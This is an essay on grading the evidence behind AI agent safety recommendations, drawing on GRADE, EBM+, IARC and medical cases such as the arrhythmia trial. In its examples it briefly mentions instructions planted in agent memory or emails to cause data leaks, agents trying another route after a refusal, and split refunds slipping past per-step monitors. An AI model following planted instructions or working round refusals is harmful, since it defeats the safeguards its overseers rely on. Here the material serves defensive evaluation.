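*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take. The experts indicated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors and harmful discrimination. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information received the most agreement, from 70 to 91 per cent depending on the risk. Agreement was 70 to 86 per cent for risk assessments before release and 62 to 87 per cent for outside audits before release.

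These percentages measure perceived effectiveness. The 91 per cent is the share of experts who agreed with a statement, not the share of risk that incident reporting removes or its chance of working. An expert who expected a small benefit could give the same answer as one who expected a huge benefit.

The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator was watching. Uuk and colleagues reasonably wanted to separate a measure's value from the problems of putting it into practice, but for many safeguards those problems are the main question. For example, human approval of an agent's actions would look excellent if everyone assumed that approvers read every request.

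High agreement is also less surprising given how the researchers chose the measures. They favoured measures that could plausibly reduce risk and measures that experts had already recommended for similar risks. They then refined a list of 37 after a survey and workshop with specialists. A future survey could include a few measures known not to work, to see whether experts reject them.

These percentages include no observations of harm, so a GRADE panel can't rate their certainty as evidence of reduced harm. The written comments are more useful because many experts compared incident reporting with successful systems in other industries, such as aviation. A panel could look for studies of aviation reporting and rate them as indirect evidence about AI. Those studies would be a better basis for a recommendation than the 91 per cent.

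The survey is also indirect evidence about AI agents in other ways. It covered the largest general-purpose models of 2024, and only some of its measures, such as restricting a model's autonomy and tool use, dealt with agents directly. The responses that Riggs and colleagues summarised in 2026 are newer and concern agents, but they too are mostly positions without the cases behind them.

Little is known about how well AI experts have judged safeguards in the past, and the survey won't change that, because no later event could show that someone was wrong to "agree" that a measure would work under ideal conditions. To build a track record, a survey would have to ask for forecasts with a number and a date, such as the percentage of attacks that a particular safeguard will stop in a test next March. Trials later contradicted expert advice on hormone therapy, which suggests some caution about expert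 opinion until such a record exists.

### Why 76 experts may count as five

Averaging expert opinions cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. Suppose each expert estimates a safeguard's effect and all are about equally accurate. The correction for repeated test runs also applies here, with ρ as the correlation between any two experts' errors. If ρ is 0.2, the correction divides a panel of 76 experts by 16, so they count as about five independent experts. A thousand experts would also count as about five, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ. Nobody knows ρ for AI specialists, but the calculation shows why it is better to find people with different sources of information than to find more people.

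Uuk and colleagues had reason to expect the experts they surveyed to share the same errors. They found experts partly through papers they considered influential, peers' recommendations and their own professional networks. Half the research team worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Only 76 of the 303 people they approached took part, and the percentages they report imply response rates of about 29 per cent among people at non-profits and 12 per cent in industry. Six respondents came from industry, where people are most likely to have seen safeguards in use. The researchers warn that the sample may over-represent the people most worried about AI.

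Adding more people from industry would create a different problem. Ten engineers at one company may all be relying on the same logs, and they share an interest in making its products look good. A panel can ask each expert which observation most influenced their answer. If 40 experts name the same incident, their answers rest mainly on one piece of evidence.

Conflicts of interest are a particular problem for recommendations about AI agents because the people with the most direct experience often work for the companies that sell them. Schünemann and colleagues want panels to apply the same conflict-of-interest rules to expert evidence as to panel discussions and decisions. A panel could sensibly let a vendor's engineer fill in the form and answer questions, but not vote on a recommendation about the vendor's product.

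### A rule for opinion-only recommendations

The Semmelweis Framework sorts recommendations into four classes by the kind of evidence behind them. The lowest class is for advice based on expert judgment, which includes panel experience, case reports and reasoning from mechanisms. Nagavci and colleagues say panels should word such advice as "consider" or "consider avoiding", add "based on expert judgement", and never issue it as a strong or conditional recommendation. The panel must also record why advice is needed. If it can't justify giving any, it should say that it is making no recommendation and, where appropriate, propose research.

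This is a good way to handle opinion, but the lowest class is too broad for agents. An expert who has watched 50 deployments would get the same label as one who has watched none. The class also includes engineering arguments, which vary widely in strength and need their own assessment. The framework is still largely untested, because its authors developed it on 30 published recommendations and haven't measured whether graders agree when using it.

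A grader can combine its wording with GRADE's demand for observations:

1. Ask the experts what they have seen or read that supports the recommendation.
2. If they point to studies, rate the studies, with deductions for indirectness where the systems or circumstances differ.
3. If they report deployments and outcomes, treat the reports as a case series. The certainty will nearly always be very low. Label it "expert evidence" and state the number of deployments.
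4. If they offer only conclusions, give no certainty rating and write "expert judgement only". Use "consider" if developers need advice now, and otherwise make no recommendation.

The exception is a good practice statement, which a panel issues without a grade. According to Nagavci and colleagues, GRADE introduced this category for actions that are clearly necessary or beneficial, where a formal review would take a lot of work and add little. "Cancel an agent's passwords when you retire it" would qualify. A quick test is whether the opposite advice would be sensible, and telling a company to leave the passwords working would not be.

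Panels misuse the label "good practice statement" when they apply it to advice that merely lacks evidence. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, whose manual is among the 98 that Nagavci, Gáspár and Lakatos reviewed, uses these ungraded statements when a point seems necessary and evidence is "extremely limited or nonexistent". This nearly reverses the label's original purpose, which was to exempt advice from grading when its benefit is obvious. The benefit is usually in doubt when studies are missing.

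Suppose ten of twelve experts want companies to clear their agents' memories every week, in case an attacker has planted instructions there. Five say it seems prudent, and three cite the same blog post about one attack. The other two have cleared memories weekly in 14 deployments over six months and noticed no attacks, but neither knows how they would have noticed one. Even if they would have caught every attack, finding none in 14 deployments is compatible with attacks on nearly one deployment in five. The advice isn't a good practice statement, because a company could sensibly keep the memories if its agents need them to do their work. The panel could write: "Consider clearing agents' memories weekly (very low certainty; expert evidence from 14 deployments, no comparison)."

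## Rating recommendations that rest on mechanistic reasoning

The advice to clear agents' memories rests on 14 deployments and on an explanation of why it should work. Deleting a memory also deletes any instruction an attacker planted in it. Many panel members would find this explanation more convincing than the deployments, and much published advice on agents depends on similar reasoning. Medicine has also relied on such reasoning, sometimes with terrible results.

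### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Survivors of a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats would save lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, but nobody knew whether patients who took the drugs lived longer.

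The trial recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and checked the effect with a portable heart recorder. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients went on to the randomised part, which compared the drugs with placebos.

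According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). That is about 46 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, with a relative risk of 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a follow-on trial of another drug, moricizine, which investigators also ended early after too many patients died in the first two weeks.

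Every randomised patient had already responded to one of the drugs, so a failure to suppress the extra beats couldn't explain these deaths. The mistake came later in the reasoning. Either suppressing the beats didn't prevent deaths, or the drugs did some other damage that outweighed the benefit. In the final count, 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo died from disturbed heart rhythm, and 17 and 5 died from other heart problems. The investigators still couldn't explain how the drugs had killed people. They also found no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, so watching for milder warning signs would not have revealed the danger.

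Ordinary experience hadn't revealed the harm either. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that earlier company databases covering more than 3,000 patients gave no sign of it. A doctor who put 20 patients like those in the trial on one of the drugs would have seen one or two die in ten months, and could easily have blamed their heart disease.

Advice on infant sleep went wrong in a similar way. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock reasoned that a baby lying on its back might inhale vomit and die, so he told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Studies later linked that position to sudden infant death. *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence* (Aronson, 2016) calls it "a capital mistake" to act on a mechanism before showing that the predicted outcome happens.

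Some doctors have since made the opposite error with the heart trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, criticizes them for extending its result to patients with quite different heart conditions without direct data. The original investigators had said that nobody knew whether the result applied to other patients. Applying a trial's result to new patients requires assuming that the drug will work the same way in them. That assumption is itself mechanistic reasoning, so even people who trust only trials can't avoid it entirely.

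### When the chain is complete

In *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), Howick, Glasziou and Aronson argue that cases like these discredit only bad mechanistic reasoning, much as a badly run trial doesn't discredit other trials. They would accept mechanistic reasoning as evidence if the chain from treatment to outcome has no obvious gaps and the reasoner has allowed for complexity. Aronson's warning six years later is stricter because it requires that the outcome be demonstrated first.

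*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) explains why these conditions are hard to meet in medicine. Researchers may not have found all the relevant mechanisms. One diagram of metabolism has 49 explanatory notes, some of which say only that a step is unknown, and metabolism is just the first thing that happens to a swallowed drug. Even known mechanisms can respond unpredictably to a treatment. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

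Howick's example of good mechanistic reasoning is the use of radiotherapy to treat large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. A smaller goitre lets more air through the windpipe, so radiotherapy should help these patients breathe. Researchers still ran a trial, and it found that the treatment did help. Howick questions whether the trial was ethical, given how predictable the result was.

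The goitre example is persuasive, but it relies very little on mechanism. Clinical studies had already established that the treatment shrinks the goitre and rarely causes serious harm. Only the step from a wider airway to easier breathing relied on mechanism, and that step is short and almost purely physical. In the heart trial, the untested step was from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths, which depends on most of the physiology of a damaged heart.

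### Does a causal claim need both?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson made a stronger claim for mechanism in 2007. They hold that establishing that a treatment causes an outcome requires both evidence that the two are correlated and evidence of a mechanism linking them. A correlation without a plausible mechanism, they argue, is likely to be spurious. They also cite Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that antiseptic procedures prevented deaths from childbed fever, which doctors rejected, arguably because nobody yet had a germ theory to explain it.

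Howick replies that this history counts against them. Many mothers would have lived if doctors had acted on Semmelweis's comparison without waiting for the theory. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand general anaesthesia. Bloodletting, on the other hand, had both a theory and apparently successful cases in its favour.

A trial of prayer is a harder case for Howick. In 2000, a researcher randomly divided 3,393 people who had been hospital patients at least four years earlier into two groups and arranged a prayer for one group. That group had had shorter hospital stays and shorter fevers. Anyone who requires a mechanism can dismiss this result at once, because causes don't work backwards in time. Howick would dismiss it for its methods, because deaths were no less common, the differences were tiny, and it isn't clear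 that the researcher chose those outcomes in advance. Both objections hold here, but the one based on mechanism would still hold if the trial's flaws were harder to see. A panel can make similarly modest use of mechanism when a benchmark shows a large gain from a safeguard that has no evident means of producing it.

Williamson told Howick that the thesis requires only evidence that some linking mechanism exists, and that a randomised trial could provide it. Howick objected that such a trial would then be enough by itself. Their positions lead to the same verdict when there is a large, consistent set of good trials, but differ when the trials are weak, as they usually are for AI agents.

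### Grading the evidence for a mechanism

Williamson and others developed this thesis into EBM+, an extension of evidence-based medicine that examines studies of mechanisms alongside clinical studies. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, distinguish evidence of a mechanism from a convincing story about one. They think the case for the heart drugs was mostly a story, because there was little reason to believe that reducing extra heartbeats would reduce deaths. They admit this is easier to see in retrospect.

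The EBM+ method separately rates the claim that a treatment and an outcome are correlated and the claim that a mechanism could account for the size of the correlation. Each claim gets one of seven statuses, from "established" through "arguable" and "speculative" down to "ruled out". The causal claim then gets the lower of the two statuses. Suppose good studies established that a safeguard is correlated with fewer incidents, but it was only arguable that a mechanism could account for the size of the correlation. The claim that the safeguard prevents incidents would then be arguable. Very strong clinical studies can also raise the status of the mechanism claim, which is why the method does not reject aspirin.

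To rate a mechanism, graders ask whether researchers understand the methods behind the evidence, whether independent methods produce the same result, and whether the mechanism operates in varied conditions. They also check for counteracting mechanisms that could cancel the benefit. This last check is the most useful for agents because guidance on agents rarely includes it.

Mechanistic reasoning has helped in some cases. About 5 per cent of people who took the HIV drug abacavir had a severe and sometimes life-threatening reaction, and doctors couldn't tell who was at risk. Researchers noticed that several similar drug reactions involved particular immune-system genes. This led them to a gene variant that the affected patients carried, and screening for it has greatly reduced reactions.

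Defenders of trials reply that such successes are too rare to rely on. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon on the "countless examples" of treatments that made scientific sense, and sometimes worked in animals, but failed in people. Better evidence of the mechanism doesn't always help. Parkkinen and colleagues describe dalcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart disease by improving the balance of cholesterol in the blood. They consider the evidence for its mechanism fairly good, but a randomised trial found no significant effect. Researchers later reported that it seemed to help patients with one genetic profile and harm those with another. Parkkinen and colleagues find this credible, although an explanation found after the trial would have trouble passing GRADE's test for subgroups.

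An essay from Oxford's CEBM takes a middle position, using mechanisms to interpret the conclusions of clinical studies but not counting mechanistic reasoning as evidence. Using mechanisms for interpretation is more widely accepted. *Mechanisms Matter*, a November 2026 paper that favours EBM+, notes that even the firmest supporters of orthodox evidence-based medicine consider mechanisms helpful for judging whether a result will hold elsewhere. It also finds that published reviews discuss mechanisms inconsistently or in little detail.

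Those who favor trials over mechanistic reasoning have the better record on whether a treatment works, and some of their examples involve many deaths. EBM+ is right that graders should examine mechanisms openly, since mechanisms will influence guideline panels anyway. But its tools for examining them were still beta versions in 2018, tested by the team that wrote them, so a panel grading agent safety recommendations would do better to borrow the questions than the seven-step scale.

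### Official schemes that use mechanism

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies chemicals and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Its expert groups consider studies of cancer in people and animals, along with evidence about mechanisms. For mechanisms, they look for any of ten key characteristics of substances that cause cancer, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system.

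Under rules IARC adopted in 2019, mechanistic evidence can move a substance into the highest category, Group 1, when studies of cancer in people are inconclusive. The substance must cause cancer in animals, and there must be strong evidence from exposed people that it has the key characteristics of carcinogens. In 2023 an IARC group classified PFOA, a chemical once commonly used to make non-stick coatings, on this basis. Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification. Saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats, but through a process that depends on the composition of rat urine, so in 1999 IARC moved it from "possibly carcinogenic" to "not classifiable".

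Simulated tests of agents are a bit like animal studies, and a panel could reason about them as IARC does. Suppose agents in a simulated office leak data because they follow instructions hidden in emails. If logs from real offices show agents following hidden instructions too, the simulation becomes much better evidence about real leaks. If the agents leaked data only because the simulated email program removed the sender's name, and no real program does that, the result is weak evidence about real leaks, just as rat tumours are weak evidence about human cancer when they arise through a mechanism that humans lack.

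The comparison is limited because IARC judges only whether something can cause cancer, not how often it does or whether a protective measure would help. Mechanistic reasoning is better at showing that a danger exists than that a safeguard reduces it, because one working path is enough to create a danger, while a safeguard may have to address several.

In 2020, the US National Academies published a method for reviewing public health emergency practices, such as quarantine. Their problem was closer to that of agent panels, because trials are hard to run during an epidemic. The method uses GRADE for quantitative studies, then considers whether other evidence supports or undermines those studies' findings. This other evidence includes mechanistic evidence, case reports and after-action reports, in which organisations describe what went well or badly in an emergency or an exercise.

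Companies write similar reports after software failures, which can show whether a mechanism operated as expected. If a company reports that its agent tried to open a forbidden file and the system refused, the safeguard worked as designed at least once. The report can't show what the agent would have done with the file. Companies may also be reluctant to report safeguards that failed, so it deserves some suspicion when several published reports all support a neat explanation of how a safeguard works.

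### What engineers can inspect or prove

People build software, so they can check some links in an explanation far more directly than a doctor can. An engineer can read the code that refuses a payment, run it on awkward cases, and find out whether the agent has another way to pay. For some programs, engineers can also prove mathematically that the code never breaks a stated rule. Such a proof covers every case the formal description allows, including cases that nobody tested.

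The weak point of such a proof is the formal rule, which may not match what people intended. Suppose a company wants no customer to receive more than $100 in refunds without a manager's approval, and an engineer writes the formal rule as "no refund over $100 without approval". Even if a proof showed that the software obeys this rule, an agent could still give a customer two $60 refunds without approval, because the rule limits each refund rather than the total.

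Language models often make this kind of mistake when they translate ordinary language into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the models' translations into PDDL, a formal planning language, kept the original meaning. PDDL describes the actions an agent can take, what each action requires and what it changes. Most of the mistranslations had correct syntax, so a program that checks only syntax would accept them. At these rates, if a company used the translations without review, even a flawless proof would be about the wrong rule two-thirds to three-quarters of the time.

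These figures aren't a general failure rate for formal methods, because they come from a single benchmark and a person who knows the business can catch many errors. They are still a reason for a grader to ask who checked the translation. Dantas and colleagues also conclude that no existing system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. The guarantees from monitoring during a run cover only single steps or short sequences, so the two $60 refunds would get through.

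Engineers write the code around an agent's model, but the model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody designed the individual mechanisms that produce it. In this respect the model resembles a body more than a payment system. Interpretability researchers study those mechanisms by examining a model's internal activity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes techniques that translate this activity into plain language, which could help detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

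In one study, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Such a translation can presumably read well and still be wrong, as the PDDL translations were. If a recommendation depends on a tool that detects an agent's intent to deceive, the panel should ask how often the tool is right on cases where researchers know the answer, and whether those cases resemble the agent's real work. Without such figures, an explanation based on the model's internal activity may be convincing but is still unverified.

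### Rating a chain link by link

One example is the advice to let a purchasing agent pay only suppliers on an approved list, which is meant to reduce the company's losses to fraud. The panel first writes out every condition that must hold for the list to have this effect, then notes the best evidence for each condition. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Link | Where evidence could come from | Rating |
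|---|---|---|
| The payment system refuses accounts that aren't on the list | Code, tests, perhaps a proof | High |
| The agent has no other way to pay | An audit of its cards and accounts | High, for the company audited |
| Attackers can't get their own accounts onto the list | Records of past supplier fraud | Low |
| Staff don't switch the list off when it delays an urgent order | Deployment records | Very low |
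| Attackers who can't redirect payments don't steal as much in other ways | Incident reports | Very low |

Writing the chain down usually reveals links that the advice left out. People who recommend an approved list tend to think about the payment system, which is the part they can inspect. The doubtful links involve staff and attackers, who can change their behaviour in response to the list.

Small doubts add up quickly. If the panel is 90 per cent sure of each of the five links, and the links are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

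$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59 per cent. A panel that rated the chain by its weakest link would say 90 per cent and be much too confident. To be 90 per cent sure of the whole chain, it would need to be about 98 per cent sure of each link.

The links may not be independent. A careless company might both leave the agent another way to pay and let staff switch off the list. If the same circumstances break every link, the chain could be as reliable as a single link, at 90 per cent. If no two links ever fail together, its reliability falls to 50 per cent. The 59 per cent is the chance that the whole explanation is true, not the share of fraud that the list prevents. A list that staff switch off twice a year still helps the rest of the time.

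Suppose the panel is 99, 95, 80, 70 and 60 per cent sure of the links, in the order listed, which is closer to the ratings in the table. The product is about 32 per cent. Proving the first two links beyond doubt would raise it only to about 34 per cent, while raising the last from 60 to 90 per cent would bring it to about 47. A study of how thieves respond to approved lists would therefore help far more than a formal proof about the payment system, even though engineers naturally want to prove what they can.

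All these percentages are judgments, and a panel that dislikes inventing them can use words instead. It still shouldn't call a long chain "strong" just because each link looks fairly strong by itself.

Rating the links in the chain can't reveal harms that lie outside it. The investigators in the heart trial could have rated every link from the drug to the suppressed beats correctly and still not have predicted the deaths. The panel therefore needs to search separately for ways the measure could backfire. It can ask what else the measure changes, who might respond to it, and what people will stop doing once they have it. A manager who trusts the approved list may stop reading invoices. An attacker who sees the list learns which suppliers to impersonate. After a refusal, the agent may try another route, as agents with checkers sometimes do.

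For each way a recommendation could backfire, the panel should also ask how anyone would notice. A company that counts refused payments will see its approved-supplier list working every day, but it will miss a false invoice from an approved supplier if nobody reads the invoice.

The panel can then rate two claims. The first is that one version of the payment system refuses unlisted accounts, and inspection and testing may support this with high certainty, much as they would for any other software. The second, that approved lists reduce fraud losses, is much broader, and evidence about single links supports it only indirectly. Without a study that compares losses with and without a list, certainty in this second claim would usually be very low, and a note beside the rating should identify the untested links. Here the note would mention staff overrides and thefts through approved suppliers,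 so that a company running a comparison would know to count both.

A short chain of reasoning can occasionally make a comparison unnecessary, as with the goitres. If a company wants only to remove a planted instruction from an agent's memory, and engineers confirm that deletion removes it from every copy, a trial would add nothing. The claim that clearing the memory weekly reduces harm depends on a longer chain. It holds only if attacks usually take more than a few days to do their damage, and if the agent doesn't pick up the instruction again from the email or web page where it first appeared.

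## Measuring whether graders agree and whether grades hold up

The ratings for the approved-supplier list came from one imaginary panel. A second panel with the same code, audit and fraud records might have rated the link about attackers "very low" instead of "low", and a company that read only one panel's table would not know that the two disagreed. Medical researchers have tested how often graders disagree by giving several of them the same evidence. They have also checked whether findings with high grades hold up better in later research than findings with low ones.

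### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who use only a few ratings will often agree by luck, so a bare percentage of agreement flatters them. Kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

It is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose two graders each rate 40 agent recommendations, and each calls 30 of them "very low" and 10 "low". They give the same rating to 28, or 70 per cent. If they had handed out their ratings at random, both would have said "very low" 56.25 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and both would have said "low" 6.25 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25). Chance agreement is therefore 62.5 per cent, and

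$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = 0.20$$

The low figure reflects a real problem. These totals mean the graders agreed on 24 "very low" ratings but only 4 "low" ones, so when one grader says "low", the other says "very low" six times out of ten.

Researchers commonly call a κ of up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate and up to 0.80 substantial. These labels are only a convention, and κ depends on how often graders use each rating. If each grader had used the two ratings equally often, the same 70 per cent agreement would give a κ of 0.40. If both had called everything "very low", they would have agreed every time and the formula would give zero divided by zero. Agent panels will face this problem, since most of their ratings will be low or very low, as were seven of the nine that Dantas and colleagues gave.

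Some researchers instead use AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and isn't lowered in the same way by lopsided ratings. For the 40 recommendations, AC1 is 0.52. An AC1 of 0.20 therefore usually indicates weaker agreement than a κ of 0.20.

Forty recommendations are also too few to measure κ well. The 95 per cent confidence interval in the example runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, and narrowing it to ±0.1 would take roughly 570 recommendations. Few panels will grade that many, so panels should publish the full count of who gave which rating alongside κ.

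### How well medical graders agree

The most favourable result comes from Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group completed two training exercises, then rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members.

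These figures probably describe the average of two raters rather than the agreement between one rater and another. If *r* is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is normally

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Mustafa and colleagues report 0.74 and 0.80 for three raters, and 0.79 and 0.84 for four. Single-rater values of about 0.49 and 0.56 reproduce all of the GRADE figures to within 0.01, if the abstract lists the two groups in the opposite order for three and four raters. Two trained graders would then agree only moderately, at about 0.5, though this is still far better than the roughly 0.2 that the same calculation gives for first impressions.

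The comparison has weaknesses. Everyone gave the impression first and the GRADE rating second, so some of the gain could come from spending longer on the evidence. GRADE's developers were also among the researchers.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, tested GRADE on three large reviews from their own centre, covering bronchiolitis (a lung infection in infants), torn shoulder tendons, and pain after hip fracture. Two experienced reviewers graded each review independently. The κ for overall ratings was 0.44 for bronchiolitis and 0.18 for hip fracture. In the shoulder review, one grader gave every outcome the same overall rating, so the researchers reported raw agreement (58 per cent) instead of κ.

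Agreement was even lower in a larger test for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, whose method is closely related to GRADE. In *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach*, Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012) gave ten exercises on antidepressants and arthritis drugs to 22 experienced reviewers, working in 11 pairs. Agreement on the overall grade was 0.20 on AC1, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. With four possible grades, chance agreement under AC1 is at most 25 per cent, so two reviewers gave the same grade at most about 40 per cent of the time. Reviewers from the same centre agreed slightly more often, about 46 per cent of the time.

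Both teams also measured agreement on the separate judgments behind a grade. The agency columns show AC1, and the other columns show κ, or raw agreement where the researchers couldn't calculate κ.

| Judgment | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder tears | Hip fracture | US agency, trials | US agency, observational studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
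| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 | Not graded alone |

### Why the results differ so much

Agreement probably depends most on the kind of evidence being graded. Mustafa and colleagues used only evidence that researchers had combined statistically, which gives graders a single estimate and interval. In the agency's test, one of the ten exercises included a pooled result from trials, and it was the only one with substantial agreement on both the separate judgments and the overall grade. Without a pooled interval, reviewers had to judge precision from separate studies that measured the outcome in different ways, and some of those studies reported only whether a result was statistically significant.

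The table's poor scores for precision don't hold everywhere. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, which summarises the research on GRADE's reliability, cites one study in which graders judged imprecision and risk of bias most consistently and indirectness least consistently. Imprecision may be easy to judge when graders have a pooled interval in front of them.

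Training graders on a shared set of rules seems to improve agreement more than general experience does. The participants in the favourable test had just practised the same method. In the agency's test, centres could choose how to combine the separate judgments into a grade, and agreement on those judgments didn't predict agreement on the grade. More experienced reviewers agreed more often on most of the separate judgments but less often on the final grade, possibly because they had developed their own habits for combining the judgments.

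Hartling and colleagues traced some of their disagreements to rules that nobody had settled. Some reviewers, but not others, thought that any evidence, even one study, deserved "low", and kept "very low" for no evidence. The reviewers also had no settled rule for turning a score from 0 to 9 on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale into a high, medium or low risk of bias.

Evidence about agents has nearly all the features that made medical graders disagree. Studies use different benchmarks and outcomes, so graders can rarely pool them. The evidence includes both controlled comparisons and incident reports, and most ratings fall at the bottom of the scale, where Hartling's reviewers disagreed about what the rating terms meant. A first panel on agent safety should expect agreement closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

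### The same agent with different files

In these medical tests, every grader received the same evidence. Real panels also have to find the evidence. Naik and colleagues measured how much that matters when they tested AgentStripes, their scale for released agents. When a second panel of AI judges rated the same files, 27 of 30 agents got the same level (κ 0.79). In another comparison, a different panel rated the agents, using a different selection of files for most of them. Only 11 of 22 agents kept their level, and κ fell to 0.09, which is no better than chance.

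The judges saw a median of 11 files per agent, out of a median of about 134, because a program ranked files by name and included them up to a fixed text limit. For nine agents, moving files with safety-related names to the front changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, although no final level changed. Two panels given identical files differed on only 6 of 54 ratings.

On the capabilities that both panels rated, agreement stayed high even when the files changed (0.81 on a scale like κ's). That figure alone would have hidden the problem, because it leaves out every case in which one panel gave a rating and the other said it couldn't tell. When Naik and colleagues counted "couldn't tell" as an answer, the figure dropped to 0.63. A panel that tests its own graders should also count it, because "no rating" is a common and important answer when evidence is thin.

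All the judges came from one family of AI models, and no human rated the agents, so the judges may have made the same mistakes. They also agreed poorly on some capabilities that matter for safety. Agreement was 0.37 on whether an agent keeps untrusted input separate and 0.22 on whether it reports its failures.

A panel grading recommendations should test its search for studies as well as its grading. Two people could search separately and grade what they find. If their grades differ, the panel should first check whether they graded the same studies.

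### Experts judging safety proposals

Human experts on AI safety also disagree a great deal when they judge research without detailed rules. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher agreed 53 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, so this is equivalent to a κ of about 0.06.

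The discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the pair who hadn't been in the conversation, which is a good test because two people who have just talked tend to agree. Agreement was 49 per cent overall and reached 68 per cent only for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

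The final benchmark kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed on these pairs an estimated 77 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent on a stricter measure that covered 50 of them. Neither figure measures how often safety researchers agree in general, because the selection removed the hard cases.

Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that participants had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion. Choosing a promising project is also a different task from rating completed studies. Still, the result resembles the first impressions in the test by Mustafa and colleagues, and is a reason not to let a panel of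 specialists rate evidence by intuition.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on an independent review panel to grade AI companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first of nine companies with a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

An overall score doesn't show how much the reviewers agreed, so readers also need each reviewer's grades. Suppose eight reviewers had scored each company, and the scores for each company had a standard deviation of 0.8. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the gap of 0.38 between first and second place could easily be due to the choice of reviewers. The gap would be much more convincing if all eight had put the same company first.

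### Software that grades evidence

Automation is an obvious response to inconsistent graders, because a program that applies fixed rules will always give the same evidence the same grade. The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool applies written decision rules to each reason for rating evidence down, under human oversight. The developers are evaluating the rules and interface of a first version and plan to add generative AI features later.

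Graders who follow such rules can agree with each other and still be wrong. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015) describes an older tool in which researchers answer a structured questionnaire and a statistical model turns their answers into a GRADE rating. Independent researchers using the questionnaire agreed well, with a weighted κ of 0.79 (weighting gives partial credit for near misses). The tool's ratings agreed much less well with a standard GRADE assessment, with a weighted κ of 0.35 (interval 0.09 to 0.87), even after the developers had corrected the tool for being too strict about inconsistency. It isn't certain that the standard assessment was right, so the low agreement doesn't prove that the tool was wrong.

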